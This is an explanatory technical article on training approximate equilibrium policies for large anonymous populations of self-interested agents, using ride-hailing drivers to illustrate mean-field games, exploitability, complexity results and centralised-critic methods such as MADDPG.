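# Learning approximate equilibrium policies for large anonymous populations with centralised training and decentralised execution

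## The problem: many self-interested agents who affect each other only through numbers

A ride-hailing driver who has just dropped off a passenger has to decide where to look for the next one. The platform may suggest a zone, but the driver is free to wait or drive somewhere else instead. The chance of finding a fare in a zone falls as more drivers choose it, regardless of which drivers they are.

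Road traffic and food delivery each involve thousands of agents, the drivers, who look after their own earnings and whose payoffs depend on how many others take each action. Reinforcement learning can produce decision rules for these agents through trial and error. A platform can run the training centrally, in a simulator where it sees every car, but each driver later has to act on what that driver can see. The aim is an approximate equilibrium, a set of rules in which no driver could gain much by switching to a different rule while everyone else keeps theirs.

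### Definitions

In a *stochastic game*, all $N$ agents act at each step $t$. If the situation is $s_t$ and the agents' actions are $a_t=(a_t^1,\dots,a_t^N)$, agent $i$ receives the reward $r^i(s_t,a_t)$, and the next situation is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on $s_t$ and $a_t$, written $s_{t+1}\sim T(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$.

An agent's *local state* $x^i$ is the part of the situation that belongs to that agent, such as the driver's zone. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in local state $x$. The *population distribution*, or mean field, is the share of agents in each local state:

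$$\mu(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x^j=x]$$

Where crowding depends on what agents choose, $\mu$ records the share taking each action as well.

*Anonymity* means that the other agents matter only through these shares: $r^i(s,a)=r^i(x^i,a^i,\mu)$, and the probabilities of agent $i$'s next local state depend on the same three quantities. Swapping any two other drivers leaves driver $i$'s earnings unchanged. Anonymous agents need not be identical. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Discretized Multinomial Distributions and Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, let every player have a different payoff function. Many training methods do assume one shared reward function, so we drop the superscript on $r$ from here on.

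The remaining formulas follow Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*. The *value* of a policy is the total reward an agent expects from it, with later rewards counting for less. If the population distribution holds steady at $\mu$, and $\gamma<1$ is the discount per step,

$$J(\pi;\mu)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(x_t,a_t,\mu)\Big]$$

A *best response* is a policy with the highest value when everyone else's behaviour stays fixed: $\mathrm{BR}(\mu)=\arg\max_{\pi}J(\pi;\mu)$.

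For the equilibrium conditions, write $J^i(\pi^i;\pi^{-i})$ for agent $i$'s value when the others use the policies $\pi^{-i}$. In a *Nash equilibrium* no agent can gain by changing policy alone: $J^i(\pi^i;\pi^{-i})\ge J^i(\pi';\pi^{-i})$ for every agent $i$ and every alternative $\pi'$. An *approximate equilibrium* allows a small gain, at most $\epsilon$:

$$J^i(\pi^i;\pi^{-i})\ \ge\ J^i(\pi';\pi^{-i})-\epsilon$$

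*Exploitability* is the gain available to one agent who switches to a best response while the rest of the population carries on. If everyone uses $\pi$, and $\mu^\pi$ is the distribution that results,

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi';\mu^{\pi})-J(\pi;\mu^{\pi})$$

It is zero exactly at equilibrium, though in a large simulator finding the best response can take a training run of its own.

This last formula keeps $\mu^\pi$ fixed while one agent deviates, so it treats the agent as *non-atomic*, meaning too small to shift the distribution. Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis (2025) defend that assumption for drivers in *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms*, arguing that there are enormous numbers of drivers and that they differ only in location.

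### Two zones, worked through

*Learning Individual Policies in Large Multi-agent Systems through Local Variance Minimization* (Verma and Varakantham, 2022) illustrates its model with a city of two zones holding 0.2 and 0.8 of the drivers. We can call the zones North and South, and suppose that a driver in each zone earns 1 minus that zone's share of the drivers. Drivers then earn 0.8 in North and 0.2 in South. If moving is free, a driver who leaves South for North gains 0.6.

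Strictly, the driver's own arrival crowds North a little. In a fleet of 1,000, it raises North's share to 0.201, and the gain is 0.599. In a fleet of ten, the gain is only 0.5, and the non-atomic assumption starts to look unreliable.

Let $x$ be the share of drivers in South. South pays $1-x$ and North pays $x$, so no driver gains by moving when $1-x=x$, at an even split where everyone earns 0.5. A split of 0.52 to 0.48 is an approximate equilibrium with $\epsilon=0.04$, because a driver in the fuller zone would gain 0.04 by leaving.

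The exploitability of the original 0.8 to 0.2 split depends on how the split comes about. Suppose every driver follows the same policy of going South with probability 0.8. The average driver earns $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=0.32$, a driver who always goes North earns 0.8, and exploitability is 0.48. If instead the same 800 drivers out of 1,000 always go South, each of them could gain 0.6 by switching, and the other 200 could gain nothing. The average gain is again 0.48, but the set of policies is only a 0.6-equilibrium, because the definition uses the largest gain available to any agent.

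The example so far covers a single step. If the lopsided split lasted forever and drivers discounted at $\gamma=0.9$, staying in South would have a value of $0.2/(1-0.9)=2$, compared with 8 for staying in North.

### Why aim for an equilibrium, and what it can cost

A platform would naturally aim to maximise total revenue. In the two-zone city, total pay is $2x(1-x)$, which peaks at the even split, the same split as the equilibrium. But if South instead pays a flat 0.2 however many drivers go there, while North still pays 1 minus its share, total pay is highest with 0.4 of the fleet in North earning 0.6 each and the rest in South earning 0.2 each, for a total of 0.36.

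That plan won't hold if drivers can choose where to go. Any driver in South could triple their pay by going North, so drivers keep moving until North has 0.8 of the fleet and pays 0.2, the same as South. At this equilibrium, the total is 0.2 and no driver earns more than under the plan.

The revenue-maximising plan therefore relies on people obeying it when they would do better by disobeying. Verma and Varakantham (2020), in *Value Variance Minimization for Learning Approximate Equilibrium in Aggregation Systems*, argue for equilibrium as a goal because a platform that maximises its own profit sacrifices some suppliers, who then have a reason to leave. Sadeghi and Smith (2019), in *On Re-Balancing Self-Interested Agents in Ride-Sourcing Transportation Networks*, start from the same conflict. In their model, the company wants short pick-up times, the drivers want profit, and the company can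 only steer them indirectly, by sharing information or paying them to relocate.

Two policies can earn a platform nearly the same profit but spread income among drivers very differently, which the platform would miss if it tracked only profit. In *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, Wang and Fielbaum (2026) simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan under two relocation policies, one reacting to lost requests and one planning on a demand forecast. With every driver complying, the platform's daily profit was $136,500 under the reactive policy and $136,600 under the forecasting one. Driver income between the 10th and 90th percentiles ranged from $513 to $672 under the reactive policy and from $284 to $685 under the forecasting one.

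Wang and Fielbaum then replaced the compliant drivers with language-model agents, each pursuing its own net income. The agents declined about 80% of relocation offers, but only 25% once they could read the platform's rules. *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers* (Ashkrof, Correia and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 576 Uber and Lyft drivers in the US and found that a longer drive to a recommended area made them less willing to go, while surge pay and satisfaction with the platform made them more willing. The survey used hypothetical choices and the other study used language models rather than people, but both support the claim that drivers ignore advice that doesn't suit them. Neither study measured whether drivers quit over unequal pay, so that half of the argument rests on plausibility.

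Selfishness doesn't always make outcomes worse. Under the forecasting policy, Wang and Fielbaum's self-interested fleet raised driver income, platform profit and the share of requests served by about 10–12% each over full compliance.

Still, an equilibrium can be wasteful, and the flat-pay city is a version of the oldest example, which the economist Arthur Pigou gave in 1920. One road always takes an hour. A second takes an hour multiplied by the share of drivers on it. Everyone takes the second road and spends the full hour, though an even split would bring the average down to 45 minutes. The ratio of the two, 4/3, is the *price of anarchy*. According to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), 4/3 is also the worst possible ratio when travel times rise linearly with traffic, steeper congestion can push it arbitrarily high, and an upper estimate for Singapore came to between 1.11 and 1.22.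 (The flat-pay city does worse, at 1.8, because the 4/3 limit applies to travel times and not to earnings.)

Ride-hailing drivers sometimes go offline together so that the platform detects a shortage and raises prices. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (2022) proves that this can be a Nash equilibrium, and that in a dense enough market it lowers the drivers' total pay. Li and colleagues found that a single city can have several equilibria, including some "wild goose chases" in which drivers spend their time travelling to distant passengers. Training could converge to a wild goose chase equilibrium and still show zero exploitability.

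An approximate equilibrium can produce a better or worse outcome than an exact one. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, chained ten copies of Pigou's network and found a traffic pattern in which every driver's route is only about 1% slower than the fastest one, yet travel time is 9% lower than at the exact equilibrium. In other networks, the same kind of tolerance makes travel times worse. (Their $\epsilon$ is a percentage of the best available cost, not the fixed amount defined above.) Low exploitability means that agents have little reason to deviate, so the quality of the outcome has to be measured separately.

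### What counting saves

A general game with many agents is too large to write down and solve, because the payoffs can differ for every joint action, meaning every assignment of an action to each agent. With 1,000 agents and 5 actions each, there are $5^{1000}$ joint actions, a number with 699 digits, and each extra agent multiplies it by five.

In an anonymous game only the counts matter. The number of ways to divide $n$ agents among $k$ actions is

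$$\binom{n+k-1}{k-1}=\binom{1004}{4}=42{,}084{,}793{,}751$$

Forty-two billion entries would fit on a large disk, and one more agent adds only 0.4%. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou note that a full description of an anonymous game, with a payoff table for each player, takes on the order of $n^k$ numbers, compared with $nk^n$ for a general game.

The saving depends on $k$ staying small, because counting helps much less with a large number of possible actions and states than with a large number of agents. With local states added, say 20 zones with 5 actions in each, there are 100 zone-and-action pairs to count, and the number of possible counts for 1,000 drivers is roughly $10^{143}$.

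Even a game that is small enough to store can be hard to solve. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou found an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of players, for any fixed accuracy and fixed number of strategies, but they call it impractical. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) proves that finding near-exact solutions is PPAD-complete with seven strategies and an $\epsilon$ that shrinks exponentially as players are added. Nobody knows a fast general algorithm for the class PPAD. These results make it appealing to train policies to reach a modest $\epsilon$ instead.

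### Four ways to train the agents

*Centralised training, decentralised execution* (CTDE) lets the trainer use information from all agents, so long as the finished policies act only on what each agent observes. It usually involves a centralised critic, a value estimator that takes all agents' observations or actions as input during training and is discarded afterwards. MADDPG, which Lowe and colleagues published in 2017, uses such a critic. Verma and Varakantham point out that MADDPG trains agents towards best responses without aiming at equilibrium itself. Their own methods add a central coordinator that evens out earnings among drivers in the same zone.

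*Independent learners* do without the shared information. Each agent learns from its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the rest of the fleet as part of its environment. *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2009) studied agents that mostly stick to one action for a stage, try others occasionally, and then switch to whichever earned the highest reward. In simulation, thousands of such agents could settle in a few thousand rounds. The paper's convergence guarantee holds only for games that settle when all agents keep switching to best responses at once. The two-zone city isn't such a game, because from the 0.8 to 0.2 split all the agents move North, earn nothing there, and move back South.

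*Mean-field methods* replace the individual agents with their distribution, $\mu$. Training alternates between two steps: one representative agent learns to do well against $\mu$, and the trainer then computes the new $\mu$ that would result if everybody behaved that way. A solution of this game with infinitely many agents is an approximate equilibrium of the finite game. Laurière and colleagues explain that the equilibrium's $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero as the population grows, provided that the agents are alike and interact only through the distribution. Simply alternating the two steps can lead to cycling, as with the two-zone drivers, so practical versions average or smooth the updates.

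*Opponent modelling*, by contrast, treats the other agents as individuals to predict. An agent estimates their policies, or how they learn, and uses the estimate to choose its own actions, perhaps to influence them. This makes most sense in small groups. Kash and colleagues argue that as numbers grow, trying to influence others becomes less useful than learning a good response to them. One driver among thousands can't teach the rest to stay out of North, but knowing roughly how many are heading there can help. In Kash and colleagues' simulations, statistical information about what other agents were doing could speed up convergence by a factor of ten.

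## Checking that the game is anonymous enough, large enough and solvable

Training can fail because of the game rather than the algorithm. The agents may differ too much, there may be too few of them, or the game's structure may make the usual methods fail. A designer can check for most of these problems before training, using a description of the game and a few simulator runs.

### Are the agents interchangeable?

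Real drivers aren't identical. Some have electric cars that need charging, and some have vans. If the differences fall into a few *types*, the designer can add the type to the local state, so that a driver's state is "North, electric" instead of "North". Payoffs then depend on how many agents of each type are in each zone, and the game is anonymous again. However, this multiplies the number of local states by the number of types. Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this approach also needs exact symmetry within each type and far fewer types than agents.

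Drivers who all differ slightly don't fit into types. For such cases, Yardim and He turn the finite game into an "induced" mean-field game. At the start, each agent $i$ has its own reward function and transition probabilities, which may depend on exactly who is where. The conversion has three steps:

1. For each agent, average the rewards and transition probabilities over every way of shuffling the other agents, so that only the counts matter.
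2. Extend these functions to all possible distributions. A hundred agents can produce a share of 0.03 or 0.04 but nothing in between, so the missing values have to be filled in, without making the functions any steeper.
3. Average over the agents, which leaves one reward function and one set of transition probabilities for everybody.

Two numbers describe how much this distorts the original game. The largest gap between any agent's true transition probabilities and the averaged ones is $\alpha$, and the largest gap in rewards is $\beta$. Both are zero if the agents are identical and anonymous. Suppose that the game lasts $H$ steps, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that everyone plays the equilibrium of the induced game. Yardim and He prove that no agent in the original game can then gain more than

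$$\epsilon = O\!\left(\frac{1-L^H}{1-L}\Big(\frac{H^2}{\sqrt N}+\alpha H^2\Big)+\beta H\right)$$

Here $L$ is the largest factor by which one step of the game can magnify a difference between two population distributions. The $\sqrt N$ term comes from having finitely many agents. The $\alpha$ and $\beta$ terms come from differences between agents, so adding agents doesn't reduce them.

If only rewards differ, any policy earns within $\beta H$ of what it would earn in the averaged game, so an agent who switches policies can gain at most $2\beta H$. With $\beta=0.01$ and 20 steps, that is 0.4 out of a possible 20. Differences in movement have a larger effect, because a driver who ends up in an unexpected zone starts the next step there. If $L$ is above 1, this effect can grow exponentially with the horizon.

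### When one participant is large

Yardim and He's result also requires a game with no dominant players, meaning that each agent's influence on the others is at most of order $1/N$. A company that owns 300 of a city's 1,000 cars violates this condition even if all the cars are identical, because it can move 30% of them at once.

The flat-pay city from earlier shows the problem. At its equilibrium, 800 of the 1,000 drivers are in North, earning the same 0.2 that South always pays. Suppose one company owns 300 of the cars in North. If it sends half of them South, North's share drops to 0.65 and its pay rises to 0.35. The company's cars now average 0.275, at least until independent drivers move in. Testing only single-driver deviations would have given an exploitability of zero.

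The usual remedy is to remove the company from the population distribution and model it as a separate player. *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Games* (Huang and Yang, 2021) points to a line of research on such "major players". Drivers who coordinate, for example by logging off together to raise prices, need similar treatment. A platform that sets prices is less of a problem if its pricing rule stays fixed, because the rule is then part of the environment.

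### Why an infinite-population equilibrium nearly works for N agents

Suppose every agent uses $\hat\pi$, the equilibrium policy of the mean-field game, and $\mu$ is the distribution the game predicts. In a real fleet of $N$ agents, the share of agents in each zone differs from $\mu$ for two reasons. Agents move at random, so the share fluctuates by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$, like the share of heads in $N$ coin tosses. An agent who deviates from $\hat\pi$ also shifts the shares by about $1/N$. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which trains policies for thousands of agents from recorded data, splits its error in the same way.

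If rewards and transitions change gradually with $\mu$, each policy's value in the real fleet is within some small $\delta_N$ of its value in the mean-field game. Write $J^N(\pi',\hat\pi)$ for the value to an agent who uses $\pi'$ in a fleet of $N$ where everyone else uses $\hat\pi$. Then

$$J^N(\pi',\hat\pi)\le J(\pi';\mu)+\delta_N\le J(\hat\pi;\mu)+\delta_N\le J^N(\hat\pi,\hat\pi)+2\delta_N$$

The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ is a best response to $\mu$. So a deviating agent gains at most $2\delta_N$. The proof is shortest when crowding doesn't affect movement, which is the case *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) works through. The agents then move independently, and the deviator's path is the same as in the mean-field game, so only the rewards can differ.

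How fast the gain shrinks depends on what else we assume. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) shows that the gain vanishes as $N$ grows, assuming only that rewards and transition probabilities are continuous, but gives no rate. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) proves a rate of $1/\sqrt N$ for a fixed horizon, assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are *Lipschitz*, meaning that a change in $\mu$ shifts them by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

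Huang and Yang get the faster rate of $1/N$ in linear-quadratic games, where an agent's state changes linearly with its own state, its action and the population averages, plus noise, and its costs are quadratic. Their result also requires two Riccati differential equations to have solutions over the whole period. According to Huang and Yang, proofs usually give only $1/\sqrt N$ because of the inequality used to bound costs. Huang and Yang instead calculate the deviator's best response in the full $N$-player game and compare its cost with the cost of conforming. *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (2026), a model of trading around changes to a financial index, also finds a gain from deviating of order $1/N$, even though the agents' paths differ from their predicted values by order $1/\sqrt N$. This is plausible for smooth problems, since a small error near an optimum changes the objective by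 only about the square of the error.

Both rates can appear in the flat-pay city. If each driver goes North with the mean-field equilibrium probability of 0.8, a driver's own arrival makes North slightly more crowded than predicted, so a driver who always goes South gains $0.16/N$. Random fluctuations in crowding don't change average pay, because pay falls linearly with crowding and quiet days make up for crowded ones.

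Now suppose that North runs out of parking at a share of 0.8, and that the payoff there falls five times as fast beyond that point. The mean-field equilibrium is the same. But quiet days no longer make up for crowded ones, so the gain from always going South shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$.

| Drivers | Typical fluctuation in North's share | Gain from deviating, straight-line pay | Gain from deviating, limited parking |
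|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.0016 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.00016 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.000016 | 0.005 |

With limited parking, a driver in a fleet of 100 can earn 38% more by deviating, compared with under 3% more in a fleet of 10,000. So a capacity limit near the equilibrium is a reason to want a larger fleet before trusting the approximation.

### Long horizons can need far more agents

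The table covers a single step. Over $H$ steps the errors add up and can compound. Yardim and colleagues' bound on the gain is of order $H^2/\sqrt N$ if $L<1$, $H^3/\sqrt N$ if $L=1$, and $H^2L^H/\sqrt N$ if $L>1$. Doubling the horizon without changing the bound would take 16 times as many agents if $L<1$ and 64 times as many if $L=1$. If $L=2$, each extra step more than quadruples the number of agents needed.

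The constants are large too. Suppose a city has 20 zones and 20 steps, $L=1$, crowding affects pay but not movement, and pay changes one-for-one with the distribution. By their explicit formula, guaranteeing a gain below 1 (out of a possible 20) takes well over 100 million drivers. The true gain is probably far smaller than this bound. The formula is useful for seeing what makes the approximation worse, but not for checking whether 5,000 drivers are enough, which a designer can do by simulating them.

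However, the exponential growth does occur in some games. Yardim and colleagues construct a game with six states and two actions where the agents start split between Left and Right. Every two steps, each agent lands on one side at random, and the chance of landing on Left rises steeply with the share of agents who were there before. With infinitely many agents, the split stays at exactly half. With 10,000 agents, the first draw typically leaves an imbalance of around 0.01. Each round multiplies this about fivefold, to 0.05 and then 0.25, and soon all the agents are on the same side, where the mean-field policy does badly. Unless $N$ is at least of order $2^H$, the gain from deviating grows in proportion to $H$. $2^H$ is about a million for 20 steps and about a billion for 30.

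The infinite-population approximation fails for this game. In the finite version, a different policy still leaves agents little to gain per step by deviating over a long horizon.

Infinite-horizon games behave similarly. If no step ever magnifies a difference between distributions, the error bound is of order $1/\big((1-\gamma)^3\sqrt N\big)$, so raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 requires a million times as many agents for the same guarantee. If steps can magnify differences, the error may shrink as slowly as $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$. At that rate, halving the error when $\gamma=0.9$ would take about 96 times as many agents.

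The warning sign is self-reinforcing crowding. If movement doesn't depend on the population, the exponential problem disappears. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026), which covers agents who act in batches, has a similar requirement for its $1/\sqrt N$ bound, namely that the population must not dominate how individual agents move. A simple test is to start the simulator from two slightly different distributions and see whether the gap between them grows.

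### A definition that leaves out the outliers

Most approximation results bound the gain from deviating on average, which leaves room for a rare agent with a lot to gain. Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, want a bound that holds for every agent at once. When starting states have no upper limit, they generally get it only by leaving some agents out. In their *$(\epsilon,\delta)$-Nash equilibrium*, the condition is

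$$\text{gain of agent } i\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every } i \text{ with } |x_0^i|\le N^{\delta}$$

where $|x_0^i|$ is the distance of the agent's starting state from a central point. Agents who start further out may be able to gain any amount. The radius grows with the population, and $\delta$ can be larger if the game responds more gently to changes in the distribution. Under one common assumption $\delta$ must be below ½, so with 10,000 agents the radius is just under 100. Under their strongest assumption, nobody is left out.

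The new definition permits a policy that serves a few extreme agents very badly. A designer can't choose whom to ignore, because that depends only on agents' starting states. But the definition doesn't limit the share of agents left out, which is small only if extreme starting states are rare. It makes no real difference in a city with a fixed list of zones, since a large enough radius includes every zone. It would matter for a quantity with no upper limit, such as traders' wealth. The theorem covers only "sufficiently large" populations and gives no minimum size.

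### Which class does the game belong to?

A large anonymous game can still be hard to solve, as the endless back-and-forth in the two-zone city showed. Whether an algorithm has a guarantee depends on the game's structure. *Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark suite for mean-field games, defines several classes of games, some of which overlap.

In a *contractive* game, alternating between best responses and new distributions always converges. Write $\Gamma(\mu)$ for the distribution that results if everyone best-responds to $\mu$. The game is contractive if, for some $\kappa<1$ and all distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$,

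$$\lVert\Gamma(\mu)-\Gamma(\nu)\rVert_1\le\kappa\,\lVert\mu-\nu\rVert_1$$

Their example has two states and a penalty for switching between them. If the crowding penalty is at most 1 per step and $\gamma=0.9$, avoiding crowding forever is worth at most 10. With a switching penalty above 10, everyone stays put whatever the others do, so $\Gamma$ is constant and $\kappa=0$. Cui and Koeppl prove that if agents pick their best response from a finite list of policies, as they do when they always take the single best action, $\Gamma$ can be a contraction only if it is constant. In the two-zone city, a change in South's share from 0.49 to 0.51 sends the whole fleet to the other zone. Adding a little randomness to the agents' choices smooths out this jump and can restore convergence, but to a slightly different equilibrium.

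A *monotone* game is one where crowding puts agents off. The reward splits into two parts, $r(x,a,\mu)=\psi(x,a)+g(x,\mu)$, the transition probabilities don't depend on $\mu$, and for all $\mu$ and $\nu$

$$\sum_x\big(g(x,\mu)-g(x,\nu)\big)\big(\mu(x)-\nu(x)\big)\le 0$$

The standard example is a beach with a bar, where people want to be near the bar but dislike a crowd. The two-zone city also qualifies. With $g(x,\mu)=-\mu(x)$, the sum is minus the squared differences between the two distributions, so it can't be positive. If the sum is strictly negative whenever the distributions differ, there is only one equilibrium distribution, and several algorithms provably find it. If people instead like crowds and there are two bars, everyone gathering at the first bar is one equilibrium and everyone gathering at the second is another.

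A *potential* game has a single function of the distribution whose slope gives every agent's reward, so maximising that function gives an equilibrium. For rewards that split as above, the test is whether an extra agent in state $x$ affects the reward in $y$ exactly as much as an extra agent in $y$ affects the reward in $x$. In Magnino and colleagues' example, agents spread out through four connected rooms, and each receives a reward of $-\log\mu(x)$, which is lower in crowded places.

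*Cyclic* games break that symmetry as completely as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, adding scissors players hurts paper, while adding paper players helps scissors. Learners can keep cycling through the strategies without settling. Rock-paper-scissors satisfies the monotone inequality only with equality, so the guarantee of a unique equilibrium doesn't apply.

In a *dynamics-coupled* game, the population affects which state an agent moves to next, and sometimes also what it earns. In an epidemic, for example, the chance of catching the disease rises with the share of people infected. Magnino and colleagues note that researchers have studied this class less than the others.

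### Why ride-hailing isn't monotone

Ride-hailing looks monotone at first, since more drivers in a zone means less money for each. But a driver who gets a trip ends up wherever the passenger is going, and a driver who doesn't get one stays behind. If $q_x(\mu)$ is the chance of getting a trip in zone $x$ and $D(x'\mid x)$ is the share of trips from there that end in $x'$, then

$$p(x'\mid x,\mu)=q_x(\mu)\,D(x'\mid x)+\big(1-q_x(\mu)\big)\mathbf 1[x'=x]$$

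Say a zone has 100 requests, 60% of them for the airport. Each driver waiting there has a 30% chance of being at the airport next if 200 drivers are waiting, but only 15% if 400 are. The transition probabilities depend on $\mu$, so the game is dynamics-coupled and, by definition, not monotone.

This matters because the usual uniqueness proof stops working. Suppose a strictly monotone game had two equilibria, a policy $\pi$ with distribution $\mu$ and a policy $\pi'$ with distribution $\nu$. Against $\mu$, $\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi'$, and against $\nu$ the reverse is true. If we add these two inequalities, the $\psi$ terms cancel, and the sum in the monotone condition has to be zero or more. Under strict monotonicity, the sum is negative unless $\mu=\nu$, so the distributions must be the same. But the terms only cancel if a driver following $\pi$ goes to the same places however the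 other drivers are distributed, which isn't the case in ride-hailing.

One city had several equilibria in Li and colleagues' model, which suggests that uniqueness can fail here. A designer could restore monotonicity by assuming that drivers stay in the zone they choose and that crowding only lowers their pay, but this leaves out the passengers' effect on where the cars end up. It may be better to keep the realistic model and accept the lack of a guarantee. Algorithms sometimes work without one, as fictitious play (responding to the average of past distributions) did on some of Magnino and colleagues' non-monotone games.

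### What the hardness results rule out

Without helpful structure, a mean-field game can be hard to solve. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding an approximate equilibrium of a finite-horizon mean-field game is PPAD-complete, even with only two steps and transitions that don't depend on the population. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution for a particular combinatorial reason, and the PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) explains that reason.

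One of their proofs encodes an ordinary two-player game as a mean-field game. Half of the population starts as player 1 and half as player 2. In the first step, each agent moves to a state that represents one of its player's strategies. In the second, it receives that strategy's payoff against the mix of strategies in the other half. A fast algorithm for mean-field games would therefore also solve two-player games quickly, which nobody knows how to do. So replacing thousands of agents with a distribution doesn't remove the difficulty, which in these results grows with the number of states and actions.

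If the population affects movement and the game has no end, even finding a distribution that stays constant under a fixed policy is PPAD-complete.

One-shot anonymous games are easier to solve when there are few strategies. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* notes that if all players have the same payoff function, an exact equilibrium can be found in polynomial time. For players with different payoff functions, *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2007) finds an approximate equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Its error is of order $s^2\lambda$, where $s$ is the number of strategies and $\lambda$ is how sensitive a player's payoff is to one other player's choice. With five strategies and 1,000 players who each affect the others' payoffs by about 1/1,000, the error is about 0.025, up to a constant factor.

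An *approximation scheme* can reach any accuracy we choose, but greater accuracy takes more running time. *An Efficient PTAS for Two-Strategy Anonymous Games* (2008) reports that an early scheme for two strategies took $n^{O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ steps, and it gives a faster one. With 1,000 players and $\epsilon=0.1$, the early scheme would need something like $10^{300}$ steps. *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (2016) puts the limit for polynomial-time algorithms at an error of about $1/n$. Doing even slightly better would yield a scheme whose running time is polynomial in both $n$ and $1/\epsilon$. None of these algorithms is meant for games with many steps and local states.

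The hardness results rule out an algorithm that is fast on *every* game of this kind, assuming, as most researchers believe, that PPAD problems have no fast general solution. They don't show that the game for any particular city is hard to solve. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) treats how often this kind of hardness occurs in practice as open to debate. Monotone games with fixed transitions are one known exception. For mean-field games with linear rewards, the proof also doesn't rule out an algorithm that is fast at moderate accuracy and slow only at high accuracy.

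Checking a policy is also much easier than finding a good one. Over a finite horizon, we can compute the population distribution a policy produces by simulating the population forward one step at a time. If we hold that distribution fixed, finding the best response is an ordinary single-agent problem, which standard methods solve quickly if there aren't too many local states. So even if a game has no guarantees, its designer can train a policy and then compute how much an agent would gain by deviating from it.

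## Choosing what the central trainer may see and do

A simulator can give the trainer every driver's zone, choices and earnings. The designer has to decide how much of this information the trainer should use and for what purpose. Papers use "centralised training" for at least four arrangements, and a single method can combine several.

| Arrangement | What happens during training | What each driver has afterwards |
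|---|---|---|
| Centralised critic | A value estimator takes other drivers' observations or actions as input | The driver's own policy, without the critic |
| Parameter sharing | Every driver's experience updates one network | A copy of that network |
| Copied updates | One driver learns from its own experience, and the trainer copies the result to everyone else | A copy of that driver's policy |
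| Central coordinator | A trained central agent suggests actions to the drivers, as in Verma and Varakantham's 2022 method, LVMQ | The driver's own policy, without the suggestions |

Parameter sharing and copied updates both give every agent the same policy, but they use different amounts of data. With 1,000 drivers, the trainer gets 1,000 pieces of experience per step from parameter sharing, compared with one from copied updates.

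With thousands of agents, some kind of shared policy is hard to avoid. Nguyen, Kumar and Lau (2018), in *Policy Gradient With Value Function Approximation For Collective Multiagent Planning*, worked with a fleet of about 8,000 taxis and ruled out computing a separate policy for each. Drivers who share a policy can still behave differently, because they are in different zones and the policy can randomise. Sharing a policy may also reduce performance only slightly. For games between two large teams, Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras (2025), in *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions*, prove that limiting a team to one shared policy lowers the result it can guarantee by at most order $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the size of the smaller team. This holds even if the members of the opposing team all use different policies.

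### MADDPG step by step

The best-known centralised critic is the one in MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which Lowe, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). Verma and Varakantham (2022) call the same method MAAC.

Each agent $i$ has two neural networks. The *actor* is the policy $\pi_i$, which turns the agent's own observation $o_i$ into an action. The *critic* $Q_i$ estimates the agent's future reward from everyone's observations, $s=(o_1,\dots,o_N)$, and everyone's actions. Every agent has its own critic, trained on its own reward, so the agents' interests can conflict. Training repeats the first three of these steps:

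1. Each agent takes the action that its actor picks, plus some random noise for exploration. The trainer stores all the observations, actions and rewards in a *replay buffer*.
2. The trainer draws a batch of stored samples and moves each critic's estimate $Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$ towards the target
$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,\bar Q_i\big(s',\bar\pi_1(o_1'),\dots,\bar\pi_N(o_N')\big)$$
Here $s'$ and $o'$ are the next observations. The bars mark copies of the networks that change slowly, which keeps the target from jumping around.
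3. The trainer adjusts the actor's parameters $\theta_i$ in the direction
$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\pi_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i}Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)\Big|_{a_i=\pi_i(o_i)}$$
averaged over the batch. The second factor measures how the critic's estimate changes if agent $i$ alone changes its action, and the first converts that into a change in the parameters.
4. When training ends, the trainer discards the critics, the slow copies and the buffer. Each agent keeps its actor, which needs only $o_i$.

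Ordinary Q-learning doesn't allow training to use information that is unavailable during execution, because the function that estimates values also chooses the actions.

The gradient in step 3 requires actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle. For a choice between zones, the actor can output probabilities instead, and the trainer follows $\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)\,Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$.

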